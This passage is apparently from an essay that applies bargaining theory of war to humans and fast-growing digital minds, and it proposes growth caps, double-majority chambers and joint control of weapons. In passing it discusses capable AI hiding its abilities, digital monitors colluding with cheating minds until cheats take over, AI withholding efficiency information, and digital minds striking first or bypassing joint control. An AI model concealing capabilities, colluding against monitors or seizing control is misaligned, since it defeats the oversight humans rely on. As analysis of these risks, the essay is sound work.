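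The threshold depends heavily on how much a war would destroy. If fighting would destroy half or more of everything, the threshold is at least 1 and bargaining cannot fail in this way. If attackers mostly captured hardware intact, as Bostrom and Shulman fear, d, the share destroyed, might be only 0.05. The bargain would then break down if the digital side's chance of winning rose from 30 percent to just over 37 percent.

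### Gradual growth can also be dangerous

*Commitment and conflict*, a doctoral dissertation, finds that relatively slow shifts in power can also cause preventive war if they persist. The same reasoning applies here if humans look further ahead. If q is the digital side's chance of winning T years from now, the test becomes δ^T × q − p > d/(1 − d).

If the same rise from 30 to 90 percent is spread evenly over nine years, no single year's change comes near the threshold, yet the total is 0.27 and the bargain fails. If the rise takes ten years, the total is 0.24 and a bargain is just possible, but digital minds would have to hand over nearly all the income for the whole decade. A peaceful settlement may therefore need to be very generous to humans at the start and much less so later.

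If the digital side's chance of winning a fight equaled its share of the population, and its population doubled every year, the bargain would fail on the first day. With digital minds at 1 percent of the population, fighting would be worth 0.79 to humans. Waiting would be worth at most 0.56, because digital minds would outnumber them ten to one within ten years. Population is a crude measure of military strength, but this shows why humans might be most tempted to attack while digital minds were still few and harmless. An attack would mean deleting some 80 million minds, perhaps conscious ones, because of what their successors might do.

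Humans might have gentler options. In one version of Mohseni's model, they can halt the move to more capable and independent AI and keep today's terms. They do so whenever they expect the later terms to be worse, even if both sides would have gained by continuing. Mohseni also finds that a plan to halt AI once it becomes highly capable can backfire, because it gives highly capable systems, even those that mean humans no harm, a reason to hide their abilities.

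Powell's model probably understates the danger that the rising side will attack first. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in models like this a rising power should keep the peace and wait, but Germany and Japan went to war in the Second World War when they were weak and rising. Digital minds that expected a human attack might likewise strike first. Goldstein limits the bargaining approach to AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, because humans do not bargain with ants when they step on an anthill. At k = 10,000, humans might be too weak for the model to apply.

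### Remedies

A remedy for the commitment problem has to slow the shift in power or make the terms of the settlement depend less on who is stronger. Most of the devices do neither. Proportional representation gives the digital population more seats as it grows, and a place in the cabinet gives humans information but no way to enforce a promise.

Some concessions even speed up the shift. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. In Powell's analysis of strategic territory, such as a mountain pass, many small concessions need not cause a war, but a single one can if it raises the other side's chance of winning by d/(1 − d) or more, which is 25 percentage points when d = 0.2. This suggests that if humans hand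 over the power grid at all, they should do it a few stations at a time.

Joint consent to copying slows the shift directly. At 2 percent a year, about the fastest change in the human cases, a digital population that started at k = 0.01 would need more than 230 years to match the human one. At 10 percent it would need 48 years, and at 25 percent about 21. But a limit on numbers alone would be easy to evade by running each mind faster or making it larger, so it would be better to limit total computing capacity. Officials would then also not have to decide how many minds are running on a chip.

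Fixed shares protect humans from being outvoted on their income, but they don't remove the temptation to take it. Mohseni's model suggests how large a share self-interest alone could sustain. Suppose an AI economy could produce 95 percent of its output without humans, and humans could destroy another 3 percent if talks failed. An AI that cared nothing for humans would concede at most 5 + 3 = 8 percent. A 10 percent guarantee would therefore need some other form of enforcement.

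Eight percent might be plenty. In the same model, if AI makes the resources humans hold s times more productive, humans need only 1/s of them to live as well as they did before AI. A tenfold improvement reduces the necessary share to 10 percent, and a ten-thousandfold one reduces it to 0.01 percent, the figure Shulman and Bostrom use. But technology can reduce the need for land, food and energy only so far, and the share an indifferent AI would concede could fall faster than the share humans need.

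That leaves enforcement that neither side controls. Humans and digital minds would have no outside guarantors comparable to Britain and Ireland, and if AI enforced their treaties, both sides would need to trust whoever built and inspected it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the related problem of how a United States with overwhelmingly powerful AI could reassure other countries. One of its ideas is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications AI systems are supposed to follow. It concedes that current training methods do not always make systems behave as intended, and that verification depends on institutions as well as engineering.

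Mohseni shows how monitoring can fail when the monitors come from the digital population. Suppose well-behaved digital minds leave 10 percent of their resources to humans, while cheats leave nothing and use the extra resources to multiply. If monitors catch half the cheats and confiscate 40 percent of what they have, a cheat loses 20 percent on average, which is more than it gains by cheating. But if the monitors are digital minds, some of them will be cheats too. Once cheats make up half the population, the average penalty falls to 10 percent, which only cancels the gain. If their share rises further, cheats take over.

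### A design to test

The design below is original and combines rules from the human cases with the arithmetic above. None of the writers cited here has proposed or endorsed it.

- **Growth:** The computing capacity that runs digital minds may grow by 10 percent a year. Changing the rate takes a majority in a human chamber and a majority in a digital one.
- **Protected subjects:** The same double majority applies to the security forces, to the guarantees below and to amendments. An ordinary parliament with proportional seats handles other shared business, and each population runs its own internal affairs.
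- **Guarantees:** Every human has a right to fixed amounts of energy, food and living space. Digital minds have a right not to be deleted or rewritten against their will.
- **Force:** Weapons, and the switches that can cut off a data centre, work only with authorisation from both chambers.

The 10 percent rate applies by default, so neither side gains by refusing to negotiate. If the default were zero, humans could block all growth by refusing, and if it were unlimited, digital minds could block any restriction the same way. The guarantees are set in physical amounts because a percentage of seats or income can lose its value as prices and populations change. Each population elects its own chamber so that a party led by digital minds cannot fill the human seats with humans loyal to it, as Burundi's ruling party does with Tutsi seats.

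At 10 percent growth a year, the ratio takes 97 years to go from 0.01 to 100, compared with a little over 13 if it doubles every year. It rises by about 60 percent in a five-year term instead of 32-fold. If the chance of winning a war again equals population share, δ^T × q − p never rises above about 0.06, far below the threshold of 0.25. It would just reach the threshold at 25 percent growth a year, so 10 percent leaves a reasonable margin unless a war would destroy very little.

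Those figures assume that 10 percent more computing means 10 percent more digital minds. If better software every year halved the computing each mind needed, the population could still more than double each year on permitted hardware. The limit would have to tighten as software improved. Both chambers would then need to know how efficient the best systems were, and digital minds would have a reason to hide that information.

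The double majority would also create the usual temptation to block one measure to win concessions on another. Turkish Cypriot members blocked tax laws in a dispute over jobs and town councils. Human members could refuse to renew the security forces' budget until digital minds accepted a lower growth rate. Keeping last year's budget in force during a dispute would limit the damage, and Belgium's caretaker governments have shown that this can work for a long time.

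The rest of the arrangement depends on joint control of force. While it lasts, a growing digital population does not directly gain a better chance of winning a conflict, so humans have less reason to fear the future. Joint control would fail if digital minds could build weapons or data centres outside the system, or bypass the second authorisation. Humans would then rely on their remaining usefulness and on the goodwill of digital minds. Mohseni argues that if an AI's goals have no natural limit, the goodwill required approaches perfect alignment as the AI becomes more capable. Humans would need much less goodwill from minds with more modest goals, which might not want what humans have.

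The growth limit also has to be international. Suppose two countries start with equal digital populations, and one limits growth to 10 percent a year while the other lets its digital population double every year. After ten years the second country has almost 400 times as many digital minds as the first, and it can overpower both the humans and the digital minds who kept to their agreement.
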